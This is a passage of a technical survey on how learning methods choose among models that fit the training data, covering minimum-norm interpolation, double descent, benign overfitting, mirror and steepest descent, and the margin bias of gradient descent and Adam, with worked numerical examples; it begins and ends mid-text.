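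The position does not extend to every problem. For yes-or-no classification with a finite VC dimension, exact minimisation is worse than the best possible method by at most a logarithmic factor, and the good inflated histograms interpolate noisy data with almost no loss of accuracy. Burla and Livni also grant that their theorem shows only that a bad convex problem exists, not how often such problems arise. They defend the worst-case approach by arguing that regularised minimisation, one-pass stochastic gradient descent and suitably tuned gradient descent succeed on every convex problem. A single counterexample would be enough to refute the claim that these methods succeed because of a property shared by all minimisers of convex losses.

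Their lower bounds also rely on losses with kinks, where the gradient jumps, and do not apply to smooth losses, for which gradient descent has better guarantees. The bounds do not settle how far short of the minimum a learner has to stop. With 10,000 examples, there are problems where every solution within about 0.000001 of the minimum fails, while every problem has a good solution within about 0.01 of it, again ignoring constants. It is not known whether there is a problem where every solution fails at some tolerance between these two.

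## The view that a stated criterion such as smallest norm should choose

When many models fit the training data, we can choose among them by a criterion stated in advance, such as the smallest norm. Anyone can then reproduce the choice, because it doesn't depend on which optimiser was run or for how long. People who know something about the problem can build that knowledge into the norm, and theorists can work out the population risk. But on some convex problems every minimiser fails, so no norm can choose a good one. Linear regression often has good interpolators, and theorems give fairly precise conditions under which the smallest-norm interpolator is one of them.

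### The shortest solution as the limit of ridge regression

Every interpolator is the sum of one solution w₀ and a null-space vector z. To find the shortest, we can look for a solution that is a combination of the training inputs, w₀ = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a for each example. Putting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot products between training inputs, and it has an inverse when no input is a linear combination of the others. Therefore

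w₀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Every null-space vector z is perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to w₀. Pythagoras' theorem then gives ‖w₀ + z‖² = ‖w₀‖² + ‖z‖², where ‖w‖ is Euclidean length, so any other interpolator is longer than w₀. For the training input (1, 2) with answer 5, XXᵀ is the number 5, a is 1 and the weights are (1, 2), as before. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same vector because each step is a combination of training inputs.

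Ridge regression, the earlier penalty on squared length, minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Since (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI), the solution is

w_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

As the ridge penalty λ shrinks to zero, the ridge regression solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, so a statistician who uses a very small penalty is already close to interpolating. Belkin remarks that statisticians still mostly overlooked the limit itself when the data were noisy, because the classical advice was to keep the penalty.

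### Smoothness as Occam's razor

The minimum-norm prediction at a new input x is a₁(x₁·x) + … + aₙ(xₙ·x), so it depends on the inputs only through their dot products. A kernel machine replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as one that decays with distance. Among all the functions that fit the data, the interpolating kernel machine has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel. For common kernels, this norm measures how rough a function is.

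Belkin calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Here, consistency means fitting the data exactly, and simplicity means smoothness. He thinks some such preference is unavoidable because most linear functions that fit a dataset predict poorly, but he grants that there is no conclusive recipe for the best choice.

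One difficulty with choosing the smallest norm is that the choice depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose someone records the first input in millimetres instead of centimetres. The training input (1, 2) becomes (10, 2), and the shortest weights become (0.48, 0.10). The new input (2, −1) becomes (20, −1), and its prediction changes from 0 to 9.5, although only the unit has changed.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, works out how far learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity. The argument concerns the simplicity of classes of classifiers, not of single functions. The classical guarantees on population risk require a finite VC dimension and get stronger as it falls, so anyone who wants them has a reason to keep the class simple. The same reasoning extends to learners that divide a large class into a sequence of subclasses, such as polynomials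 of increasing degree, and minimise training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the subclass. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

Classical learning theory doesn't support choosing the smoothest interpolator. Low capacity doesn't imply smoothness, because a class that contains only a few very wiggly functions has low capacity. The class of sine waves sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, a measure of capacity, even though it has only one adjustable parameter. Sterkenburg sets tie-breaking aside because the classical guarantees don't depend on it. The guarantees for the penalised method are relative to a sequence of subclasses fixed before seeing the data, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one sequence to another. If anything, the advice to trade fit for simplicity counts against fitting noise exactly. The case for the smallest norm must therefore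 rest on the assumption that the chosen norm suits the problem.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, population risk first falls and then rises as a model gains parameters. For many models, it peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can just barely fit the training data, and then falls again. The choice among models that fit the data equally well may explain this pattern, called double descent.

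Suppose the correct answer always equals the first feature of the input. In both training examples that feature is 1, but noise makes the recorded answers 1.0 and 1.2. A second feature is 0 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, and a third is −1 in the first and 1 in the second. The table shows the least-squares fit with one feature and the minimum-norm interpolator with two and three features. The excess risk is calculated for new inputs whose features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1.

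| Features | Weights | ℓ2 norm | Number of interpolators | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | none | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2.24 | one | 4 |
| 3 | 1.10, 0.06, 0.10 | 1.10 | infinitely many | 0.02 |

With two features there is only one interpolator. The answers differ by 0.2 while the second feature differs by only 0.1, so its weight has to be 2. With three features, that solution still fits the data if the third weight is zero, but it no longer has the smallest norm, because the third feature can account for most of the difference with a weight of about 0.1.

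In general, extra features enlarge the set of interpolators, so the smallest norm in the set cannot increase as features are added. Belkin describes an experiment that varied the number of random-wave features on a subset of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The norm of the fitted classifier rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, and the error on new images also peaked at the threshold. As more features were added, the norm approached that of a kernel machine.

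A smaller norm means a smaller error only if the norm suits the problem. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where minimizing the norm works and one where it fails. In the first, the correct answer is always 1, there are 10 noisy training examples, and each feature is 1 plus a little noise of its own. Adding features brings their average closer to a constant, and the error falls. In the second, there are 5,000 examples and the answer depends on 500 of many independent features of equal variance. As the number of features grows, the minimum-norm interpolator ends up no better than always predicting zero.

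### When fitting noise does little harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the inputs x have variance 1 along each of 10 strong directions and variance 0.001 along each of 100,000 weak directions. The answers are w*·x plus noise of variance σ², where w* uses only the strong directions.

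The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. Suppose the strong weights leave a residual rᵢ on example i. Adding rᵢ/100 times the weak part of that input to the weights removes the residual and barely disturbs the other examples. It adds rᵢ²/100 to the squared norm of the weights. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore chooses its strong weights to minimise, approximately,

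‖strong weights‖² + (r₁² + … + rₙ²)/100,

which is ridge regression on the ten strong directions with λ = 100. The model fits every example exactly, but its strong weights are those of a regularised model. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the equivalence also runs the other way, since any ridge regression is a minimum-norm interpolation with one artificial extra feature for each training example.

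Noise raises the risk in two ways. Estimating ten strong weights from 1,000 examples adds about 10σ²/1,000, as in ordinary regression. The corrections along the weak directions also affect new predictions slightly. The dot product between the weak parts of two different inputs has a mean square of 100,000 × 0.001² = 0.1, so the correction for example i adds about (rᵢ/100)² × 0.1 = rᵢ²/100,000 to the risk. A thousand of them add about 1,000σ²/100,000. The total is

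σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ².

The ridge effect also shrinks the strong weights to about 1,000/(1,000 + 100), or 91%, of their correct values, which leaves just under 1% of the signal's variance unexplained.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved a general version in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

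r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

If m equal directions remain, both ranks are m. If one direction dominates the rest, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. If k* is less than a certain constant fraction of n, the noise adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected risk, up to constant factors. Otherwise it adds at least a constant multiple of σ². The theorem assumes that the average answer is a linear function of the input and that the inputs and the noise rarely take extreme values.

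In the example, r₀ to r₉ lie between 101 and 110, far below n = 1,000, while r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 100,000. If we take the constant to be 1, k* is 10 and the formula gives 0.02σ² again. The theorem also bounds the error in the signal by a multiple of ‖w*‖²v₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n and n is large. This bound is much looser than the 1% estimate above. If each variance were instead half the one before, r_k would be 2 and R_k would be 3 for every k, so no k would qualify and the harm from noise wouldn't go away with more data.

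These guarantees hold for the minimum-norm interpolator but not for interpolators in general. Adding tz to the weights, where z is a null-space vector of length 1, keeps the exact fit. But the inputs have a variance of at least 0.001 in every direction, so the mean squared change in the model's predictions on new inputs is at least 0.001t². This is at least 1,000 when t = 1,000, and it grows without limit as t increases.

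### What any interpolator must lose to noise

Muthukumar and colleagues also asked how well an interpolator could do if it were chosen by someone who knew w*. Since Xw must equal Xw* plus the noise, the error w − w* has to satisfy X(w − w*) = ξ, where ξ is the column of noise values. The excess risk is the squared length of w − w* after each direction has been scaled by its standard deviation. Minimising it is another minimum-norm problem, this time with pure noise as the answers, and the smallest possible excess risk is

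ξᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ξ,

where B contains the training inputs rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. They show that this is of order σ²n/p when p is much larger than n, for Gaussian inputs and some others. For Gaussian inputs its exact average is σ²n/(p − n − 1).

| Weights p, with n = 1,000 | Smallest average excess risk of any interpolator |
|---|---|
| 1,002 | 1,000σ² |
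| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² |
| 100,010 | 0.01σ² |

So even a perfect tie-breaking rule can't avoid the peak of double descent near the threshold. If the number of weights p stays at a fixed multiple of the number of examples n, the loss doesn't vanish as n grows, so interpolation can become harmless only if p grows faster than n. In the example with 10 strong directions, the minimum-norm interpolator's loss of 0.02σ² is only about twice the loss that no interpolator can avoid.

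The averaging that dilutes noise can also dilute the signal. Suppose the p features are waves of different frequencies and the training inputs are n evenly spaced points. Each low-frequency wave then has higher-frequency counterparts that take the same values at those points. If the true function is one of the low-frequency waves, the minimum-ℓ2 solution splits its weight equally among the p/n matching waves, so the true one keeps a fraction n/p. Muthukumar and colleagues call this signal bleed. With 5,000 examples and 30,000 independent features of equal variance, the minimum-ℓ2 solution likewise keeps on average a sixth of each true weight.

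The remedy is to rescale the features before minimising the norm. If sⱼ is the scale of the j-th of these look-alike waves, with the true one numbered 0, the true wave keeps the share

s₀² / (s₀² + s₁² + s₂² + …).

A large s₀ protects the signal, but it helps only if someone has favoured the right features before seeing the data. The criterion's dependence on units is therefore also how prior knowledge enters it. The scales can favour a few features only up to a point, because many others must together keep enough weight to absorb the noise. The two effective ranks express these two requirements.

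### Sparse solutions and the ℓ1 norm

If only a few features matter but nobody knows which, rescaling is not an option, but the ℓ1 norm is a natural choice because it favours solutions with many zeros. With random features and no noise, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator exactly recovers a weight vector with k nonzero entries out of p, given on the order of k ln(p/k) examples. For 500 relevant features out of 30,000, k ln(p/k) is about 2,000.

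The same preference hurts when the answers are noisy. A minimum-ℓ1 interpolator generally has exactly n nonzero weights, so it has to fit the noise with n features instead of spreading it over all p. Even the n most convenient features can reproduce only a limited amount of noise with small weights. Muthukumar and colleagues use this limit to prove that, with no signal and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the excess risk is at least of order σ²/ln(p/n). Raising p/n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the unavoidable loss of order σ²n/p by a factor of 100 but only halves this bound.

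Their solution uses both norms. First, a sparse method such as the Lasso, which minimises the squared loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm, estimates the signal without interpolating. Then the learner returns the interpolator closest to that estimate in Euclidean distance, which spreads the leftover noise over all the features. With the best sparse methods and Gaussian features, the excess risk is of order

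σ²(k ln(p/k)/n + n/p).

No interpolator can achieve a better rate over all problems of this kind. For k = 10, n = 1,000 and p = 100,000, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.01. This rule still minimises a norm, but the norm measures distance from a data-based estimate instead of from zero.

Adding features to a minimum-ℓ1 interpolator can make its risk fall, rise and fall again. Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, analyse this interpolator as the limit of the Lasso when the penalty goes to zero. They assume Gaussian inputs, a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and a fixed fraction of nonzero true weights, and let the number of samples n and the number of features p grow in proportion. The risk falls just beyond the interpolation threshold and again when p/n is very large. If the fraction of nonzero weights is small enough, the risk also rises in between. It then has three descents, counting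 the one below the threshold, whereas the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator often has only two on the same problem.

During the last descent, the risk falls towards the risk of always predicting zero but stays above it, so this descent is no reason to add features without limit. In this setting, the number of relevant features grows with p. If 1% of the true weights are nonzero and p/n is 100, there are as many relevant features as examples, which is too many for a sparse method to identify.

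### Ties broken continuously

Some results hold for a whole family of criteria. In *Data Selection for ERMs*, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025) study a setting where someone who can see a large dataset picks n examples from it and trains a fixed learning rule on only those. In linear regression with p weights, the selected inputs may not span all p directions. Many weight vectors then fit the selected examples equally well, and the rule has to choose one.

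Hanneke and colleagues ask for rules that do this continuously, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the weights. No rule for choosing a minimiser can be continuous on every dataset. With one weight and one example with input x and answer 1, the weight must be 1/x, which has no limit as x approaches zero. They therefore require continuity only on datasets of at most p linearly independent inputs. The minimum-ℓ2 interpolator qualifies because (XXᵀ)⁻¹ varies continuously on such datasets. They state that any rule that picks the minimiser with the lowest value of a continuous penalty also qualifies.

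The selector may also give the chosen examples different weights in the loss. For the minimum-norm rule, 2p well-chosen examples are always enough to match the loss of training on the whole dataset. With p examples, the loss can be p + 1 times as large in the worst case. This happens when a model with one weight is fit to the examples (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Training on both gives a weight of 1/2 and an average loss of 2.25, while training on either one alone gives an average loss of 4.5. With fewer than p examples, the ratio of the two losses has no finite bound, and this holds for every rule that satisfies the continuity condition.

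The corresponding proof for linear classifiers shows why continuity matters. Suppose many points lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space and are labeled at random. Some plane correctly separates any three, but every plane misclassifies nearly half of the whole set. Now suppose the positive points move up by a tiny amount and the negative ones move down by the same amount. The sheet now separates all the positive points from the negative ones. But a continuous rule trained on three of the shifted points returns almost the same classifier as before the shift, so that classifier still gets nearly half of the whole set wrong.

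A discontinuous rule can avoid this argument because its output can change sharply after an arbitrarily small shift in its input. Hanneke and colleagues describe one that classifies the whole dataset correctly from p selected examples. It draws the boundary through those points and uses their order to decide which side is positive. The widest-margin classifier, which is continuous, needs p + 1 examples, and with p or fewer its worst-case error is one half. Requiring continuity therefore prevents a rule from using the selected examples as a code, but it also limits what the rule can achieve with very few of them.

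### The same solution for a different loss

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, raises an objection that applies even when the norm suits the inputs. In regression, any loss that is zero only at the correct answer has the same interpolators as the squared loss, and so the same minimum-norm interpolator. But different losses can have different best predictors on new data, so a minimum-norm interpolator that is nearly optimal for the squared loss generally can't be nearly optimal for the others too.

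Choosing the smallest norm can give poor predictions when the goal is to minimize something other than the squared loss. Shamir studies inputs with a few informative features and a very large number of weak Gaussian ones, where the minimum-norm interpolator behaves on new data like the best linear predictor for the squared loss. Suppose the answer is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, whatever the input. The best constant prediction is the mean, 1, under the squared loss and the median, 0, under the absolute loss |y − f(x)|. In Shamir's setting, the interpolator would predict about 1 and have an average absolute loss of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for always predicting 0. Nothing in training would reveal the mistake, because the model fits every training example exactly, which makes both losses zero.

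Something similar happens when the model applies a nonlinear function s to w·x, as a single artificial neuron does. Fitting s(w·x) = y exactly is the same as fitting w·x = s⁻¹(y), so the minimum-norm solution is a least-squares fit to the transformed answers. Noise that averages zero before the transformation usually has a nonzero average afterwards, so the weights converge to the wrong values.

Even with the squared loss, the minimum-norm rule can fail to find the best linear predictor. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, the answer is eˣ, and the variance of the weak features is proportional to eˣ. An example with larger weak features needs smaller weights to absorb its residual, so the minimum-norm rule allows a larger residual there. In effect, it weights each squared residual by e⁻ˣ. The best linear predictor has weight 1.10 on x, but the interpolator's weight on x tends to zero.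 This leaves an excess risk of about 0.41 that more data and more features don't remove.

Benign overfitting still occurs in regression with the squared loss when the average answer is linear in the input, because the true weights are then optimal however the examples are weighted. In Shamir's setting, it also occurs without linearity if the weak features have the same variance for every input and don't depend on the informative ones, although the learned model is then compared only with the best linear predictor.

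Classification requires less because only the sign of the prediction has to be right. The widest-margin classifier is the shortest w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example. If the informative features leave y w·x below 1 on an example, the weak features have to make up the shortfall, which adds its square to the squared norm. Examples at 1 or above add nothing. The classifier therefore minimises the average squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x)², over the informative features.

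Whether overfitting is benign then depends on whether minimising the squared hinge loss also gives few errors. Shamir proves that it does when a linear classifier separates the true labels with a positive margin and random errors flip a small enough fraction of them. How small depends on the distribution of the inputs. Any fraction below one half is small enough for some symmetric distributions, such as two separable clusters that are each symmetric about their centre and whose centres lie on a line through the origin. For some other distributions, minimising the loss gives a classifier no better than a trivial one.

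## The view that the training algorithm makes the choice

Training can apply a criterion that nobody has stated. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the minimum-norm interpolator. Researchers who hold that the algorithm makes the choice therefore study the optimiser, its starting point and the parameters it adjusts. They have fairly complete proofs for linear models and partial ones for neural networks. Several results from 2026 complicate the account for Adam and Muon, two optimisers used to train large language models.

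### Gradient descent in linear regression

The gradient of the squared loss on one example is 2(w·x − y)x, a multiple of the input x. With learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, gradient descent on the summed loss replaces w by

w − 2η[(w·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ].

Every training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always equal their starting values plus a vector in the span of those inputs.

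Suppose training converges to an interpolator w_end from w_start. Any other interpolator is w_end + z for some null-space vector z, which is perpendicular to w_end − w_start. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w_end + z − w_start‖² = ‖w_end − w_start‖² + ‖z‖².

When gradient descent converges, it therefore finds the interpolator nearest its starting point, which is the minimum-norm one if it starts at zero. If the training inputs are linearly independent, a small enough step size η ensures convergence, because each step multiplies the column of errors Xw − y by the matrix I − 2ηXXᵀ, which then shrinks every error column.

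When the only training example is the input (1, 2) with answer 5, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at each step. Starting from zero, the weights go through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) towards (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they converge to (3.4, 0.8) instead. That second model predicts 6 on the input (2, −1), as it did before training, because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input. The starting weights alone determine the prediction on any such perpendicular input.

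The argument uses only the fact that gradients lie in the span of the inputs, so it covers more than plain gradient descent. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* extends it to other losses that are lowest at the correct answer, to steps computed from a random subset of the data, and, when the weights start at zero, to momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. With each of these changes, training takes a different path to the same endpoint. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately leave the span. Vaswani and colleagues show that versions of Adam and its predecessor AdaGrad that rescale with a full matrix stay inside it, but almost everyone uses the weight-by-weight versions, which need less computation.

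### Mirror descent and steepest descent

Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by measuring distance differently. The user picks a strictly convex function ψ of the weights, the potential, and each step subtracts the loss gradient from ∇ψ(w) instead of from w. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describe a step as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the current weights. Closeness here means a small Bregman divergence,

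D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′)·(w − w′),

which is the gap at w between ψ and its tangent plane at w′. If ψ is half the squared length, D is half the squared distance and mirror descent is ordinary gradient descent.

The proof carries over. Now ∇ψ(w_end) − ∇ψ(w_start) is the combination of training inputs, so it is perpendicular to w − w_end for every interpolator w. Expanding the definition of D then gives

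D(w, w_start) = D(w, w_end) + D(w_end, w_start).

Mirror descent thus reaches the interpolator with the smallest divergence from its starting point, and if it starts where ψ is lowest, it reaches the interpolator with the smallest ψ. For example, the potential ψ(w) = Σⱼ (wⱼ log wⱼ − wⱼ) is lowest at (1, 1). From that starting point, on the same training example, mirror descent ends at about (1.35, 1.82) and gradient descent ends at (1.4, 1.8). One can therefore choose the potential to produce a particular bias, as *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) does.

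Something similar seems to hold for real networks. In *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, Azizan, Lale and Hassibi trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with several potentials from the same starting weights. All the runs fitted the training data. The potential close to the ℓ1 norm left many weights near zero, while one based on the ℓ10 norm left almost none there. They also varied the starting weights and measured every endpoint's divergence from every start. Each run's endpoint was closer to its own start, under the divergence of its own potential, than any other endpoint was. Their theorem explains this only approximately, and only if the start is close to the set of interpolators. The endpoints also had different test errors.

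Steepest descent is a different generalisation, and it behaves less neatly in regression. It takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given length under some norm. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its slope. On the single example (1, 2), starting from zero, these methods reach (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5/3, 5/3) respectively, each the smallest solution under that method's norm.

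*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* gives a case with two training examples where the pattern fails. The inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0), the answers are 1 and 10, and the algorithm is steepest descent under the ℓ4/3 norm, which lies between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The solution it reaches depends on the learning rate and is not the minimum-norm one, even as the step size approaches zero.

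Sign descent also fails on these two examples. With tiny steps from zero, all three weights first rise to 1/3, where the first example fits. The third weight then falls while the others keep rising, to about (2.58, 2.58, −1.92). Finally the first weight falls back, and training ends at (0.33, 4.83, −4.17). The largest entry is 4.83, but (1, 4.5, −4.5) also fits both examples, and its largest entry is only 4.5. The sum of all past gradients determines the weights in mirror descent. Sign descent replaces each gradient by its signs before adding it, so the order of events matters. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) repeats the warning that steepest descent need not have a description like that of mirror descent in linear regression.

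### The same model with different parameters

Rewriting the same model in different parameters can also change which solution gradient descent finds. Suppose each weight wⱼ of a linear model is computed as uⱼ² − vⱼ², and training adjusts u and v. The model can still represent every linear function. If every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at the same number c, all the weights start at zero, whatever c is.

Let gⱼ be the slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ. With tiny steps, uⱼ changes at the rate −2gⱼuⱼ and vⱼ at the rate 2gⱼvⱼ, so one grows exponentially while the other shrinks. If qⱼ is the total of −gⱼ over the training time so far, then uⱼ = c exp(2qⱼ), vⱼ = c exp(−2qⱼ) and

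wⱼ = c²[exp(4qⱼ) − exp(−4qⱼ)] = 2c² sinh(4qⱼ).

The vector q is a combination of training inputs, as the change in w was before. Training u and v by gradient descent is therefore mirror descent on w. The slope of the potential in wⱼ is ¼ arcsinh(wⱼ/2c²), where arcsinh is the inverse of sinh.

When c is large, wⱼ/2c² stays small, where arcsinh is nearly linear, so the potential is almost proportional to wⱼ² and training finds the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator. When c is tiny, the potential's slope is about ¼ log(|wⱼ|/c²) with the sign of wⱼ. The logarithm is large but varies little between weights of ordinary size, so the potential is almost proportional to |wⱼ| and training approaches the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The table gives the result for the training input (1, 2) with answer 5.

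| Starting value c | Final weights w | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | −2.46 |

All four runs use the same data, loss and optimiser, and start from a model that predicts zero everywhere. They differ only in the scale of the starting parameters. That scale can't be exactly zero, because every slope with respect to u and v would then be zero and training would never change the parameters.

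Matrices show a similar effect. When gradient descent trains a weight matrix W by adjusting two matrices whose product is W, researchers often observe a bias towards a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, the factors by which W stretches its principal directions. A small nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, under the squared loss, training finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the training data, in the limit of infinitesimal starting values and steps. Others later proved this for inputs that satisfy an extra condition.

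### Why classification leads to the widest margin

In classification with the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues proved that, on linearly separable data, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction from any starting point. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this linear model as the simplest neural network, a single unit with no activation function.

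The logistic loss is close to exp(−m) when m = y w·x is large, so each example contributes approximately exp(−m)·y·x to the descent direction. The factor exp(−m) is e ≈ 2.7 times as large for an example with m = 1 as for one with m = 2. If the weights become ten times as long in the same direction, these values of m become 10 and 20, and the ratio grows to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. In the long run, only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, noticeably influence the direction, and the starting weights become negligible as the total grows. If the direction settles, it must therefore be a combination of the support vectors with no negative coefficients. These conditions identify the shortest vector ŵ for which y ŵ·x ≥ 1 on every example, and ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction.

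The full theorem also shows that the direction does settle. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

and for almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded. The direction approaches its limit only at the rate 1/log t, whereas the loss falls like 1/t.

An example with an exact solution shows how slow this is. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1, and training minimizes the exponential loss in tiny steps from zero. The two weights evolve independently and equal log(1 + t) and ½ log(1 + 4t) at training time t. The vector ŵ is (1, 0.5), so the ratio of the second weight to the first should approach 0.5.

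| Training time t | Weights | Ratio | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.69, 0.80) | 1.16 | 0.7 |
| 100 | (4.62, 3.00) | 0.65 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | (9.21, 5.30) | 0.58 | 0.000125 |
| 100,000,000 | (18.4, 9.90) | 0.54 | 0.0000000125 |

Halving the remaining gap in the ratio requires squaring the training time, so a run that stops when the loss looks negligible may still be far from the maximum margin.

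Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep changing long after it has fitted every example. If the limiting classifier misclassifies a held-out example, the loss on that example grows like log t, even while the boundary improves. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes over the data. Between pass 50 and the end, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This pattern agrees with the theorem, although the theorem doesn't cover this network.

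Steepest descent has a simple description here, though not in regression. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* proves that, with the exponential loss, steepest descent for any norm approaches the largest possible margin measured with that norm, from any start and with any sufficiently small learning rate. On the single example (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent ends in direction (1, 2), coordinate descent in (0, 1) and sign descent in (1, 1). The early steps that spoil the pattern in regression do not change these directions, because they add only a bounded amount to weights that grow without limit. The ℓ1 case had earlier helped to explain AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers and amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss.

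The result depends on how quickly the loss falls as m grows. If it falls only as a power of m, distant examples keep some influence and gradient descent may not reach the maximum margin.

### What is proved for networks

Most of the theory for deeper models assumes that the network is homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) have this property, so doubling every weight of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. As in the linear case, only the direction of the parameter vector θ affects the predicted class. The corresponding margin problem is to minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y f(x; θ) ≥ 1 on every training example.

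In 2019, Lyu and Li proved that once gradient descent has fitted the data, any direction it approaches satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. A point that satisfies them is stationary, meaning that no small change allowed by the constraints shortens θ to first order. A year later, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for a broad class of homogeneous networks. In 2025, Tsilivis and colleagues extended the stationarity result to steepest descent under any norm.

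A stationary point has the maximum margin for a linear classifier, but its margin may be far from the maximum for a network. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can fit the inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), both with label +1, by giving each input its own unit, which needs a squared parameter norm of about 4. It can also fit them with a single unit whose incoming weights point along (1, 0). This needs a squared norm of 20 because both inputs extend only 0.1 in that direction, so the margin relative to the squared norm is about a fifth as large.

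Gradient descent can end at the worse solution. If the second unit starts with incoming weights near (−1, 0), it outputs zero on both inputs, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. The first unit then has to fit both examples alone. The resulting direction is stationary, as the theorem requires, but it isn't the global optimum.

Even if gradient descent reached the global optimum, that would only tell us about the network's parameters. Soudry and colleagues remark that nobody knows in general what a small parameter norm implies about the function the network computes. They expect gradient descent to have further biases that determine which of the many networks with equal parameter norm it finds.

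### Adam and its learning-rate schedule

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. It also adds a stability constant (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

If the gradient hardly changes over the averaging period, the ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. But on separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so the constant eventually dominates the denominator. The steps are then proportional to the averaged gradient, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used this to derive an ℓ2-margin bias for a version of Adam without momentum. Later theorists usually omit the constant because in practice it is negligible for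 most or all of training.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam without its stability constant approaches a stationary point of the ℓ∞ margin problem. They assume that the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin, that the network's output is a smooth function of its parameters, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). Ordinary ReLU networks aren't smooth. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with a learning rate that fell like t^(−0.8), Adam and sign descent with momentum reached larger ℓ∞ margins than the other optimisers, for both smooth and ReLU networks.

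Few people reduce the learning rate that quickly. In *Watch Your Step* (November 2026), Gronich and Vardi analysed slower schedules and found that the bias changes. The table gives the boundaries for a homogeneous network of degree L = 3 whose learning rate falls like t^(−r).

| Schedule | Range of r for L = 3 | What Adam's limit satisfies, without the stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Strong decay | above 0.67 | stationarity for the ℓ∞ margin in smooth networks, if the direction converges |
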